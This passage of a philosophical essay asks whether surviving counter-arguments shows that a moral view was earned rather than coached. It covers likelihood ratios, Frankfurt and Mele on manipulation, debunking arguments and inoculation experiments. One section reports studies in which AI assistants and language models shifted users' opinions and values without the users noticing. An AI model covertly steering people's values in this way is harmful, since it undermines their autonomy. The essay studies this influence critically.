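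In the last row of the table, all five visitors press the same point. A resident who has dealt with the first will deal with the others whether or not she earned her view, so the first challenge has a ratio of 1.8 and the other four have a ratio of 1. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry handles such cases by grouping the dependent results and treating them as one extended observation. Challengers who use quite different words can still count as one challenger, for instance if they share a teacher and so miss the same fault.

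Another kind of dependence arises when an outsider doesn't know whether there was any coaching. Even a small suspicion of coaching then limits what any number of challenges can establish. Suppose that one unearned update in ten comes with the heavier coaching and the other nine with none. Surviving five challenges then raises the probability that an update was earned to 85%. The probability peaks at about 86% after seven challenges and then declines, reaching 77% after twenty. By that stage nearly all the uncoached, unearned views have failed, and the coached ones survive more often than the earned ones.

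### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

A critic may object that figures like 0.9 and 0.5 are made up, since nobody has counted how often earned moral views survive objections. "Unearned" also covers several hypotheses, namely flattery, fear, repetition and coaching, each with its own rate of survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes a similar point, that there is almost never a way to calculate how probable the evidence would be under the hypothesis that none of the listed alternatives is true.

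The best reply is that people who use the survival test already rely on these probabilities. Anyone who counts survival in the residents' favour assumes that their view would have been less likely to survive if they had not earned it. Writing this assumption as a ratio doesn't make it less reliable, and if nobody can defend it, the problem is with the test. Precise figures are often unnecessary. If a critic grants only that each ratio is between 1.2 and 1.8, five independent survivals still raise a 50% probability to between 71% and 95%. An investigator can also replace the vague "unearned" with specific alternatives, such as "she adopted the view to please the adviser" or "the adviser rehearsed her", and compare each with "earned", though there may be others nobody has thought of.

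This seems a good enough answer for someone who changed her mind after reading a book and then argued about it with friends. It is less satisfying for the town. If the unearned figure could be anything from 0.5 to 0.95, five survivals could leave the probability anywhere between 95% and 43%, and an outsider can't tell whether they count for or against the residents. The critic is right that the calculation gives no verdict in the town's case, but it does show that we need to know what the adviser did before the visitors arrived.

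### Whether anyone can calibrate the test

Even rough estimates need a basis, which for measuring instruments is calibration. Mayo describes returning from a trip and finding that three scales all showed she had gained at least four pounds. She believed them because each scale also registered three extra pounds when she picked up three one-pound books. She could check the scales this way because she knew what the books weighed. Nobody has a set of moral updates known to be earned with which to check the survival test. Choosing updates because they survived counter-argument would be circular, and asking the learners which updates were earned is little better, as the park experiment with the altered questionnaires suggests.

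The best answer to this objection is that researchers can begin calibration with unearned updates that they produce themselves. Whether an update was earned depends on how it came about, so a researcher who controls that process can know the update is unearned without settling any moral question. Medical trials similarly use placebos to find out what happens when a drug does nothing. Peirce used the same method to test a formula by a Dr Playfair, who believed it connected the specific gravities of elements with their atomic weights. Peirce paired the specific gravity of one element with the atomic weight of another, and the formula fitted these meaningless pairs about as often as the real ones.

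For moral views, researchers could toss a coin to decide which way to push each participant, and then push by some means that has nothing to do with reasons, such as repetition or a secretly altered questionnaire. Able opponents would then argue with the participants, and the researchers would count how many kept their new opinion. (They would also have to tell everyone afterwards what they had done.)

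That count would limit how much evidence survival can give, even if nobody identified an earned update. An earned update can't survive more than 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for each challenge can't exceed 1 divided by the survival rate of manufactured views. If 88% of manufactured views survive each challenge, five independent survivals can raise a 50% probability to at most about 65%, however well earned views survive. If only half survive, the limit is 97%. Ten years with a skilled adviser would presumably protect a view better than an afternoon in a laboratory, so the true limit for the town is probably lower than such a study would find.

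The study could still mislead someone who applied its results to a teacher who knew about it. Mayo dismisses the idea that her scales weigh books correctly and go wrong only when they weigh her, because they would have to err only when she didn't already know the weight. Bathroom scales can't detect what she knows, but a teacher who knows which subjects the researchers are checking can teach those honestly and coach people on the rest.

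## Answering an objection and merely holding firm

Suppose a visitor to the town describes two couples on the same modest wage. One couple spent their spare money on holidays, while the other saved theirs for twenty years and paid the deposit on their daughter's first house. By the residents' rule, only the couple who saved did wrong. The visitor adds that people will stop saving if they aren't allowed to help their children. Four residents hear this, and all four still hold their view afterwards.

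- The first answers the objection. She says that thrift gave the parents a claim to spend their savings on themselves, but their daughter saved nothing, and the young woman she outbid for the house had not wasted any money on holidays either.
- The second revises his view. He decides that the wrong lies in taking something scarce from another child, so he still objects to buying school places, but not to paying a deposit where there are enough houses for everyone.
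- The third sets the objection aside for a stated reason. She has no reply, but says that she can't judge how such a rule would affect saving, and that two economists she trusts have studied the question and disagree with the visitor.
- The fourth does not move. He says that it is wrong all the same and asks if anyone wants more tea.

If survival only means still holding the view, all four have survived equally well. The second resident kept the central claim about school places, and he can state his new limit and apply it to other cases, though he might seem to have done worst because he gave up part of the view. If he had exempted thrifty couples without being able to say why thrift excuses a deposit but not a school place, he would have got rid of the objection without learning anything from it.

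### Why answering and revising look like learning

Answering an objection and holding firm against it are both easier for someone who knows why their view is right. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers there as well as a man who knows the way. Meno wonders why, then, anyone values knowledge more than correct opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which supposedly ran away unless their owner tied them down. He says true opinions are as useful as knowledge while they last, but people tend to lose them until they work out why they are true.

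If Socrates is right, people who know the reason for a moral view should tend to keep it when others challenge it, though pride or rehearsal can also lead people to keep an opinion.

Alison Hills, who thinks Eleanor should not have relied on her friend's word about eating meat, calls understanding the reason "moral understanding" in *Moral Testimony* (2013). On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons. They can also do this for similar cases.

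For example, someone might say that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. A student who has only memorised this sentence won't be able to explain why it would be wrong to hand in an essay that a friend gave her. A student with more understanding will see that accepting a gift isn't theft, so if theft were the only reason, handing in the essay would be fine. It still seems wrong to her, so she looks for another reason and realises that it would deceive whoever marks the essay. She has kept her conclusion and found a better reason for it, which she could hardly have done by repeating the sentence she was taught.

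In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that Hills's account is too narrow. She defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and thinks Hills can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much for it. A resident who lost a school place to a richer family's child when she was eleven might recognise the same unfairness when someone gets a summer job through an uncle, yet struggle to explain it to a visitor. A test based only on explanations would miss what she has learned, so the test should also include unfamiliar cases for her to judge.

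### The dogmatism paradox

The fourth resident could defend himself with an argument that the philosopher Gilbert Harman published in 1973 and credited to Saul Kripke. Applied to the town, it goes like this:

1. I know that buying a place at a better school is wrong.
2. So it is true that buying one is wrong.
3. Any evidence against something true is misleading.
4. So I know that any evidence against my view is misleading.
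5. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
6. So I may disregard any evidence against my view that I meet from now on.

Each step looks harmless, but the conclusion would allow anyone who once knew something to stop listening for good.

Harman replies that new evidence can destroy knowledge. As *The Kripke-Harman Dogmatism Paradox* (2011) explains, a person may at first know that a view is true, and therefore know that any evidence against it is misleading. Once she has such evidence, everything she knows may no longer support either belief, and she loses her justification for ignoring the evidence. Suppose she knows that the library closes at six because she has often read the sign on its door, but then a neighbour tells her that the council changed the hours yesterday. Even if the neighbour is wrong, she no longer knows when the library closes until she checks.

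This doesn't fully settle the matter, because someone who foresees losing her knowledge in this way might resolve never to listen to the neighbour. Kripke raised a version of the puzzle about such resolutions. Other philosophers instead reject step 4, denying that knowing something puts a person in a position to know that all the evidence against it is misleading.

Whichever reply is right, the argument doesn't help an outsider, because it starts from "I know", which a resident would say as readily in version B as in version A.

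### Losing an argument and keeping the view

The third resident, who set the objection aside, has a better defence. A schoolboy who reads an algebraic proof that 1 equals 2 may check every line and still miss the step that divides by zero. He can be sure the proof contains a mistake without knowing where it is. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that people are often in this position, even on controversial subjects. Someone can know an argument is misleading even after spending time on it, finding each step compelling and failing to find a flaw.

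More surprisingly, Fantl holds that a lack of expertise can help a person keep this knowledge. An amateur who finds no flaw in a technical argument has learned little about whether it is sound, because amateurs usually miss such flaws.

Suppose a resident is 95% confident in her view, or odds of 19 to 1. Assume for simplicity that the visitor's argument contains a flaw if her view is right and none if it is wrong. If she is an expert who would miss a flaw only one time in ten, failing to find one should lower her odds to 1.9 to 1, or about 66% confidence. If she is an amateur who would miss it eight times in ten, her odds fall only to 15.2 to 1, and she can remain about 94% confident.

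A learner who loses a debate to a cleverer opponent may be right to keep her view, and a scorer who fails her for it is partly measuring her debating skill. Fantl goes further. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fantl's open-minded person is willing to be persuaded by an argument if they have spent significant time on it, found the steps compelling and failed to find a flaw. Fantl thinks that someone who knows an argument is misleading should not be open-minded about it in this sense, and sometimes should not engage with it at all, since pretending to listen can be manipulative. If so, a learner who refuses to have her view tested against counter-arguments may be reasonable, although an observer learns very little from her refusal.

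Fantl's argument protects knowledge that a person already has, whereas people use the survival test when they are unsure whether a learner has any. Coaching could easily have produced the 95% confidence in the calculation. The schoolboy has plenty of grounds apart from the proof for believing that 1 is not 2, and the resident needs independent grounds for her view too. Her inexperience excuses her only on some subjects. She may fairly say that she can't assess an economist's model of inheritance and saving, but she needs no special training to understand a father who says he would feel he had abandoned his daughter if he didn't help her.

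Setting an objection aside should count as survival to the extent that someone can check the stated reason. If the resident says that two economists disagree with the visitor, an observer can ask who they are, how reliable they have been, and whether the adviser chose them. (A teacher can also give learners reasons for discounting objections in advance, by warning them what opponents will say.)

### Experiments on defending a view

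Hall and colleagues' park experiment with the trick clipboard suggests that fluent answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants corrected about 47% of the reversals of their answers, either at once or when the experimenters questioned them afterwards. The reversals they missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on a nine-point scale. Participants missed 31% of the reversals even when they had originally chosen one end of the scale.

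The three raters who judged the explanations placed each speaker on the same scale. Their judgements correlated at 0.59 with the speakers' own ratings for unaltered statements, and at 0.71 with the reversed ratings for undetected reversals. People therefore conveyed the opposite opinion at least as clearly as their own. The raters judged only which side an explanation supported and how strongly, so the arguments for the reversed opinions may have been worse.

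This tendency to accept and defend an altered choice is called choice blindness. The participants did all the persuading themselves, and Hall and colleagues speculate that the reversed opinions might have lasted if nobody had explained the trick.

Successfully resisting an attack can also make people more confident. Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty first reported this in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002). *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* describes how they asked students to read arguments for making everyone pass a final exam before graduating, and to list counterarguments. They told some students that the arguments were the strongest available and others that they were weak, although both groups read the same text. A third group read an unrelated article.

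The students' opinions of the exam were about the same in all three groups, but average certainty was 6.2 among those who thought they had resisted strong arguments, compared with 4.3 among those who thought the arguments were weak and 5.1 in the third group. The two groups that wrote counterarguments did equally well in number, quality and focus, so the first group's extra confidence came from hearing the arguments described as strong. It is reasonable to become more confident after answering a strong argument, but a teacher can produce the same confidence by describing an ordinary argument as the best that opponents have.

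In another experiment, students read a second message with new arguments about fifteen minutes after the first. Those who believed they had resisted a strong attack did not change their opinions significantly, while the others did. Calculations that treat repeated challenges as independent may therefore be wrong, because believing that one has resisted a hard challenge can make the next one easier to resist. People can also keep an opinion but become less certain of it, as randomly chosen students did when a computer told them their counterarguments were weak.

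*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) found similar effects in experiments with 241 and 287 American students. A computer gave every student nine out of ten for their thoughts about a message, whatever they had written. It told half of them that the score measured how well they had refuted the message, and the other half how well they had supported their own opinion. Only students who thought they had refuted the message were more certain of their opinion when the message was labelled "strong" than when it was labelled "weak". In the first experiment, their certainty averaged 7.0 and 6.1 respectively on a nine-point scale. A learner's sense of having answered an objection may therefore depend on what someone told her about her answer.

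Learners may also judge objections more harshly than arguments on their own side, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. In the best-known experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) chose 48 Stanford students, half of them for capital punishment and half against. Each read two invented studies, one finding that executions deterred murder and one finding that they did not, along with criticisms of both. The researchers varied which method was paired with which finding. On a scale from −8 to 8 for how well each study was conducted, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower.

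Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them. In an experiment covered by PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, whether an argument agreed with readers' beliefs affected their ratings of it about three times as much as its quality did. A resident who finds five faults in a visitor's argument may have looked for them only because she disliked its conclusion.

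Lord and colleagues also reported that reading both studies drove the two sides further apart, with supporters saying they had become more favourable to capital punishment and opponents saying they had become less so. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found the same pattern, but argued that the original design could not show that the evidence had polarised anyone, because everyone had read the same mixture. When they randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for each side, both supporters and opponents moved towards whichever conclusion the evidence favoured. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* adds that earlier replications found polarisation in the changes people reported, but not in their actual attitudes.

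The replications are mildly encouraging for the survival test. People judge evidence they dislike unfairly, but it still moves them a little, so at least some challenges could succeed. The replications also suggest that a scorer should measure a learner's view before and after a challenge instead of asking the learner whether it changed.

### What a scorer should record

A scorer can give a separate likelihood ratio to each of the four responses and to giving up the view. The numbers below are only illustrative. They use the overall survival rates from the earlier calculation with heavier coaching. The table assumes that coaching works entirely by supplying answers. The last two columns show the probability that the learner earned the update, starting from 50%, when the alternative is an unearned update without coaching and with coaching, respectively.

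| Response | Earned | Unearned, no coaching | Unearned, coached | "Earned" if no coaching | "Earned" if coached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the objection | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 70% | 37% |
| Revises the view | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 83% | 83% |
| Sets it aside for a stated reason | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 67% | 67% |
| Does not move | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 33% | 33% |
| Gives up the view | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 17% | 67% |

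With these numbers, merely holding firm counts against a learner, even though she keeps her view. A good answer is evidence of learning if there was no coaching, but evidence against it if coaching is the likely alternative explanation. Revision is evidence of learning in both cases because the hypothetical coach rehearsed only replies. A coach who knew how the scoring worked would also teach residents to make small concessions.

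The scorer should therefore record more than the type of response. It would help to know:

- how the learner judged several specific cases before and after the challenge, including some that nobody had discussed with her;
- whether her reply changes when the objection changes, for instance if the couple won the deposit in a lottery instead of saving for it;
- whether she notices the same fault in an argument for her own side;
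- what anyone told her about the strength of the objections or the quality of her answers;
- whether she can state the strongest opposing case to the satisfaction of people who believe it.

The people who hold the opposing view should judge whether the learner has understood it, preferably before the learner starts to reply. A couple who saved for twenty years can say whether a resident has understood why they did it or has left out the part that mattered most to them. If coached residents have learned only a weakened version of the case, the couple would have a good chance of noticing. If the adviser taught them the full case, they might pass without having earned their view, but they would at least know the best reasons for giving it up.

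Eleanor would fail this check and probably several others. The scorer could learn more by asking why she trusts her friend and what would make her stop.

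## Whether origins matter once a belief survives

Suppose a resident of version B passes every check a scorer could make. She took up the view only because the adviser coached her, but it has since survived every objection anyone has raised. Philosophers disagree about whether the coaching still matters. Most of them ask whether a person's values are really her own, or whether she is responsible for acting on them, but their arguments also bear on whether the resident learned anything.

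### Frankfurt on owning an attitude

Harry Frankfurt held that whether an attitude is a person's own depends on how it fits with their other attitudes now, not on how it arose. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, traces this to Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. For example, someone who feels like relaxing may still wish their desire to exercise would prevail. Alfred Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes a later paper in which Frankfurt wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind the desire he acts on, then as far as his responsibility goes, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt's only other condition was that the desire fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology.

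On this account, the view about school places belongs to the residents in both versions of the town because they hold it without reservation and it fits with their other views about fairness. If a hypnotist had made a resident feel sick at the sight of private tutors, and she thought the feeling absurd, it would not belong to her.

Frankfurt's account matches how people usually treat one another. A nurse may be devoted to her patients because her mother made her feel guilty about everything, but few of them would say the devotion isn't hers.

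A view that no reflection can shift is harder to interpret. *Identification, Alienation, and Devotion* (2025) discusses two opposing interpretations. Paul Katsafanas thinks that some of the commitments that define us persist even when reflection shows them to be unjustified. Richard Moran takes such persistence as a sign that the attitude is alien to the person who has it. The resident who would not move may have been defending what matters most to him, or he may simply have been stuck, and nobody could tell which from his firmness alone.

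### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known objection to Frankfurt, from 1995, concerns two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she values her work above nearly everything else. Beth is just as able but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more out of Beth, so psychologists work out which values make Ann so industrious, and neuroscientists secretly implant them in Beth and erase whatever competes with them. When Beth thinks critically about her new way of life, she endorses it as fully as Ann endorses hers. The argument goes like this:

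1. Beth's attitudes now fit together in the same way as Ann's.
2. If that were all that mattered, Beth's devotion to work would be as much her own as Ann's.
3. Ann's devotion is her own, but Beth's is not.
4. So something else matters, and the only relevant difference is how each of them came to be devoted.

Cyr retells a grimmer version, in which Beth is a sweet person who spent years training herself out of being petty and cruel. Overnight, psychologists give her the values of Chuck, who trained himself to torture animals without guilt. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him. She believes she has discovered the truth about morality, which she now considers a system designed by and for weaklings, and like Callicles she would have an answer for anyone who objected.

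Cyr defends Frankfurt by arguing that people can act freely from a character they had no control over. Nobody chooses the character they start life with, and if that ruled out freedom, no child could ever become free. The altered Beth is in much the same position as the child. Cyr illustrates this with a short story by Greg Egan about Mark, who has brain damage and receives an artificial network modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. Mark worries that his love for a woman is artificial. He later reflects that his parents and ten million ancestors are already in his head, and wonders what difference 4,000 more could make.

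This is a powerful reply to anyone who thinks that people must build their own values from nothing, but Mele doesn't think so. He argues only that someone is not responsible for an action if all of the following hold:

- for years, their values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing;
- they were responsible for having those values;
- manipulators recently, suddenly and radically changed the values without their consent;
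- as a result, they either can't bring themselves to act otherwise, or could do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave them.

A small child has no long-standing values for anyone to overwrite, so the condition does not exclude children. Mele also allows that a being who magically came into existence as an adult might be responsible for the first thing she did. His only requirement about a person's history is that it not include this kind of overwriting.

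A defender of Frankfurt can say that the manipulators wronged the old Beth by destroying what she had built, but that the new Beth's values are still her own. One of Mele's own examples lends this some support. Phil is a kind man who believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief, and the next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Mele admits it would be hard to persuade most readers that Phil isn't responsible for his good deed. Mele uses the example against a more demanding theory, but it also suggests that an implant troubles us mainly when it overturns something the person worked for or leads to something terrible.

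Mele's condition does not cover version B of the town. The change took ten years instead of one night, the residents went to the coaching sessions willingly, and their old values hardly ruled out wanting fairer schools. This doesn't clear the adviser, since there may be ways of losing responsibility that the condition doesn't describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Mele also thinks an autonomous person must be able to reflect critically on their desires and change them as a result. Years of rehearsed replies may have weakened that ability on only one subject.

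John Christman proposed a condition in 1991 that suits slow changes better. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. The answer depends heavily on when the person is asked. Beth would have fought the operation beforehand, but afterwards she thinks the dean did her a favour. In version B, a resident who might have refused in the first year to let the adviser choose the town's critics sees nothing wrong with it in the tenth.

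Christman therefore adds that the person's reflection must be reasonably rational and that nothing may be stopping them from examining themselves. Gerald Dworkin similarly requires critical reflection to be free from manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* notes that such a theory has to spell out what this involves. This makes it seriously difficult to judge the town, because if the residents' approval of the coaching counts only if the coaching was not manipulative, we can't use their approval to find out whether it was.

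Even if Frankfurt is right that Beth's new values are her own, she didn't learn them, because nobody gave her a reason to care more about philosophy. Frankfurt's followers could accept this and ask why it matters whether a person learned a view, as long as she holds it wholeheartedly and it survives every objection. One answer is that a view's origin affects how likely it is to be right.

### Debunking arguments

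A debunking argument uses the causal history of a belief to undermine it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Suppose a man discovers that somebody slipped him this pill years ago, and that he has no other reason for his belief. Napoleon did lose, but the man shouldn't feel sure of it until he has looked it up. The reasoning is:

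1. A certain process caused the belief.
2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the way the belief arose gives no reason to think it true.

Peirce expected people to reason like this when they noticed that their opinions depended on where they grew up. The usual reply is that every belief has causes, so if having causes discredited a belief, it would discredit all of them, including belief in the debunking argument. Seeing a wet street causes a woman to believe it is raining, but she would not have believed it on a dry day. Only some causes track reasons in this way, so the dispute is about the second premise.

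That premise is harder to check for moral claims than for factual ones. We can compare wet days with dry ones, but we can't compare a world where buying school places is wrong with an otherwise identical world where it is fine. We can still ask whether the teaching would have changed if one of the arguments for it had failed. It did change in version A but would not have in version B, so the debunking argument is much stronger against version B.

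A belief can survive counter-argument and still be open to a debunking argument. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, accepted the distinction between statements that are true by definition and those that are true because of facts about the world. He noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, and he suspected that he would have too if he had gone there. Both opinions survived among able people who knew the arguments on the other side, though the two opinions couldn't both be right.

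A belief with a bad origin can still become justified later. If the man who took the pill reads three good histories of Waterloo, he has excellent grounds for his belief, because the pill didn't affect his ability to read or his idea of a reliable historian. If it had also made him distrust any historian who disagreed with him, his reading would support the belief much less. Likewise, the objections that the resident of version B has met can make up for the coaching to the extent that she judged them by standards the adviser had not shaped.

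The original update would still be unearned, but she may now hold the view for good reasons, just as a man who gave up meat to impress a girlfriend may still avoid it because he later visited a pig farm. The origin of a belief therefore matters less as the learner finds independent reasons for it. But an outsider who can't tell which of her standards the adviser shaped still needs to know how it taught her.

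### The dispute over inauthentic value shifts

A recent exchange about AI concerns whether people need to notice how their values are changing. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, object that accounts like Frankfurt's assume a person's present values formed authentically. There is little agreement about what makes a change of values authentic, but they propose as a minimum that the person must be able, at least in principle, to become aware of it. Someone who can't become aware of a change can't judge whether it fits their practical identity, the central commitments that structure how they see the world and act. Buijsman and colleagues worry that people who use AI systems to help with decisions may gradually take on values without noticing, and that such "inauthentic value shifts" are harder to detect and repair than a lost skill.

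Their evidence is suggestive. In one experiment they describe, people who classified medical images with a biased AI system continued to make more errors after the experimenters took it away. This shows a lasting influence on errors rather than values. A 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues comes closer to testing values. People used an AI assistant that favoured one side to write about whether social media is good for society, and they tended to lean the same way when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it agreed with their existing opinion, compared with 30% when it disagreed.

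The philosopher Ron Aboodi replied in 2025 that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but are not a problem in themselves. An ordinary example seems to support him. Someone who moves to another country may come to care more about punctuality without noticing, and it is hard to see what has gone wrong. Aboodi also argued that concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD cultures (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Buijsman and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, that people from other cultures are especially at risk because language models tend to reflect American values.

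Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, answer that becoming alienated from one's identity is a problem in itself, and that designers of AI systems need to consider it. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, offers some support by arguing that standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often missing when an algorithm selects what people see online. If so, a rule against manipulation would not cover harmful influence of this kind.

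More recent evidence also points to unnoticed influence without obvious manipulation. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas that were not their own with one of three language models, which gave no recommendations and left the decision to them. Participants' average value priorities still shifted towards a more personal focus with all three models. Their ratings of the conversations were favourable and did not reflect the shift. The shift was temporary, so it doesn't show that anyone's identity changed.

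Buijsman and colleagues are probably right that something can go wrong without a manipulator, but their awareness condition doesn't capture it very well. People in Jakesch's experiment didn't notice the slant, but they may have been able to, and someone could have told them about it in a sentence. For the survival test, it matters more whether the influence would have worked regardless of what the reasons were. Such an influence makes an update unearned even if nobody intended it. This also partly answers Aboodi's point about culture, since people who care little about authenticity may still want to know if they have been led into a mistake.

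Aboodi's and Buijsman's views are also closer than they first appear. In a 2023 chapter, Aboodi and Shlomo Cohen argued that manipulation can be wrong because it disrespects a person's "deliberative project", their continuing effort to live by the ideals, plans and goals they have committed themselves to. This idea is similar to that of a practical identity.

### The disclosure test

One remedy for unnoticed influence is to tell people about it. In a disclosure test, an investigator tells learners exactly how their teacher taught them, then asks whether they still hold the view. In version B, residents might hear that the adviser gave them replies to rehearse before each visitor came, and that it turned away three critics because their arguments were too good. The investigator should ask about the view and the method separately, since a resident may regret the method but still think the view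 is right.

The test can distinguish some harmless methods from harmful ones. In a 2021 article on manipulation in education, Aboodi describes a teacher who holds back the objections to a popular but mistaken argument until students have felt its appeal. Most students who found this out would probably not mind, and might even admire the lesson. They would be more likely to object if they learned that the teacher had used fear or shame to stop them from questioning something.

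Either answer can mislead, however. A resident who gives up her view may be angry with the adviser and throw out good reasons along with bad ones. A resident who keeps it may have found independent grounds, or the belief may simply have stuck. (Experiments on people who learned that an AI system had misled them give some idea of how often beliefs stick.)

The most serious weakness of the disclosure test is that the adviser may have taught the residents to approve of its methods. If it has told them for years that critics are slick and that preparing for them is common sense, they will hear about the coaching and say that the adviser was looking after them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all updates are earned, and that 80% of learners with earned updates keep their view after disclosure, compared with 30% of those with unearned updates. Keeping the view then raises the probability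 that an update was earned from 50% to about 73%. If lessons in approving of the method raise the 30% to 90%, the probability falls to about 47%, and the disclosure test has the same fault as the survival test.

An investigator can make this harder for the adviser by having residents record in the first year which methods they would accept, so that others can later compare the list with what the adviser did. Residents should be able to revise the list, because people can also learn about teaching methods. For example, a child would probably veto homework if given the choice, but might later be glad that it was required.

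The investigator could also keep the method and change the conclusion, by telling residents about another town where an adviser used the same rehearsals to persuade people that they owe nothing to other people's children. If the residents say that those people were brainwashed but that their own coaching was fine, they are probably judging the method by the conclusion it led to.

It also matters who writes the disclosure. Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, argues that transparency can itself be manipulative when its provider doesn't care whether it helps people see the reasons relevant to their choice. An adviser that described its rehearsals as "support for residents facing hostile visitors" would be telling the truth in a way that discouraged people from thinking about it. An outside critic could write a blunter account. But if the adviser has taught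 residents that coaching is acceptable whatever the conclusion, they will approve of the other town's rehearsals too, and the investigator will have to ask people the adviser has never taught.

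## Experiments on preparing people to resist arguments

The earlier calculations assumed, for illustration, that coaching could raise an unearned view's chance of surviving a challenge from 0.5 to 0.88 or 0.95. Psychologists have measured the effects of a mild form of coaching since the early 1960s, and their results allow a better estimate.

### Inoculation theory

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), William McGuire thought that people can be very confident of some beliefs and still be easily swayed by the first argument against them. People tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, and if everyone around them shares a belief, they may never hear one, so they get no practice in defending it. McGuire's remedy was to expose them to a weakened attack first, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus.

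*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a typical inoculation works. The teacher makes the learner feel that the belief is open to attack, a feeling psychologists call "threat", often by warning them that an attack is coming. The teacher then presents a few weak objections and refutes them, so that the learner leaves with some replies and a motive to think of more. Increasing the threat doesn't reliably make people more resistant. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (Compton and van der Linden, 2026) suggests that learners need only enough threat to start defending themselves.

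In version B of the town, the adviser might have warned residents that visitors would accuse them of not loving their children, and then explained that a parent can read to a child every night without buying her a school place. A resident who had heard this would be ready for a crude version of the objection about parental love, and perhaps for a stronger one.

### McGuire's four health beliefs

McGuire tested the theory on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using four beliefs that hardly any of them questioned: everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, penicillin has almost always been a great benefit, people should brush their teeth after every meal, and people should see a doctor once a year. He told the students he was developing a test of analytic ability for choosing government officials. The students read essays of about 600 words, underlined the most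 important clause in each paragraph, and later rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale.

Some essays attacked a belief with two arguments and an appeal to modern research. Others defended a belief, either by giving two arguments for it or by refuting two arguments against it. McGuire prepared two pairs of objections to each belief, so a student who had read a refutation of one pair could face an attack that used either the same objections or new ones. For example, one pair of objections to yearly visits to the doctor was that the visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. The other was that the visits would encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next check-up.

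When students read neither an attack nor a defence, their average belief was 12.44. The table gives the averages after an attack.

| What students read before the attack | Same objections | New objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutations only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Refutations and supporting arguments | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Attacking an undefended belief weakened it by 2.50 points. Refuting objections beforehand prevented almost 90% of that loss if the attack used the same objections, but almost none if it used new ones. When students had also read supporting arguments, the preparation prevented about half the loss even against new objections.

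Supporting arguments alone raised belief to 13.48 when no attack followed, more than any other preparation did, but gave little protection against an attack. Refutations alone did not raise belief. A scorer who asks residents how sure they are before a visitor arrives would therefore learn little about how well they will resist the visitor's arguments.

McGuire also had some students read the attack first and the defence afterwards. This worked about as well as preparing them in advance. An adviser could therefore do much of its coaching after someone had argued against a person's new view, and a scorer who tested the view a week later might be measuring the effect of that coaching rather than how well the view had withstood the argument.

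### Protection for true and false beliefs

At the end of each session, McGuire told the students that he had written all the essays as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence or what experts thought. No part of the treatment depended on the belief being true.

One of the four beliefs, that people should have a yearly X-ray for tuberculosis, has since lost its medical support. Tuberculosis became rare in rich countries, their health services stopped routinely X-raying the whole population, and in 1974 a World Health Organization expert committee advised governments to abandon indiscriminate mass X-ray screening. The yearly X-ray may have been reasonable advice for an American student in 1961. But an inoculation that protected the student's belief from a crank's arguments would also have protected it from a doctor's correct argument that the advice was out of date.

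Inoculation can still teach people something, because a learner who follows a good reply to a bad objection gains a reason for her view. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which this seems to have happened. Participants estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and were shown a misleading petition suggesting that the scientists disagree. The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had first read an inoculation message, the average rose from 85% to 92%, which is closer to the 97% or so that reviews of the scientific literature have found.

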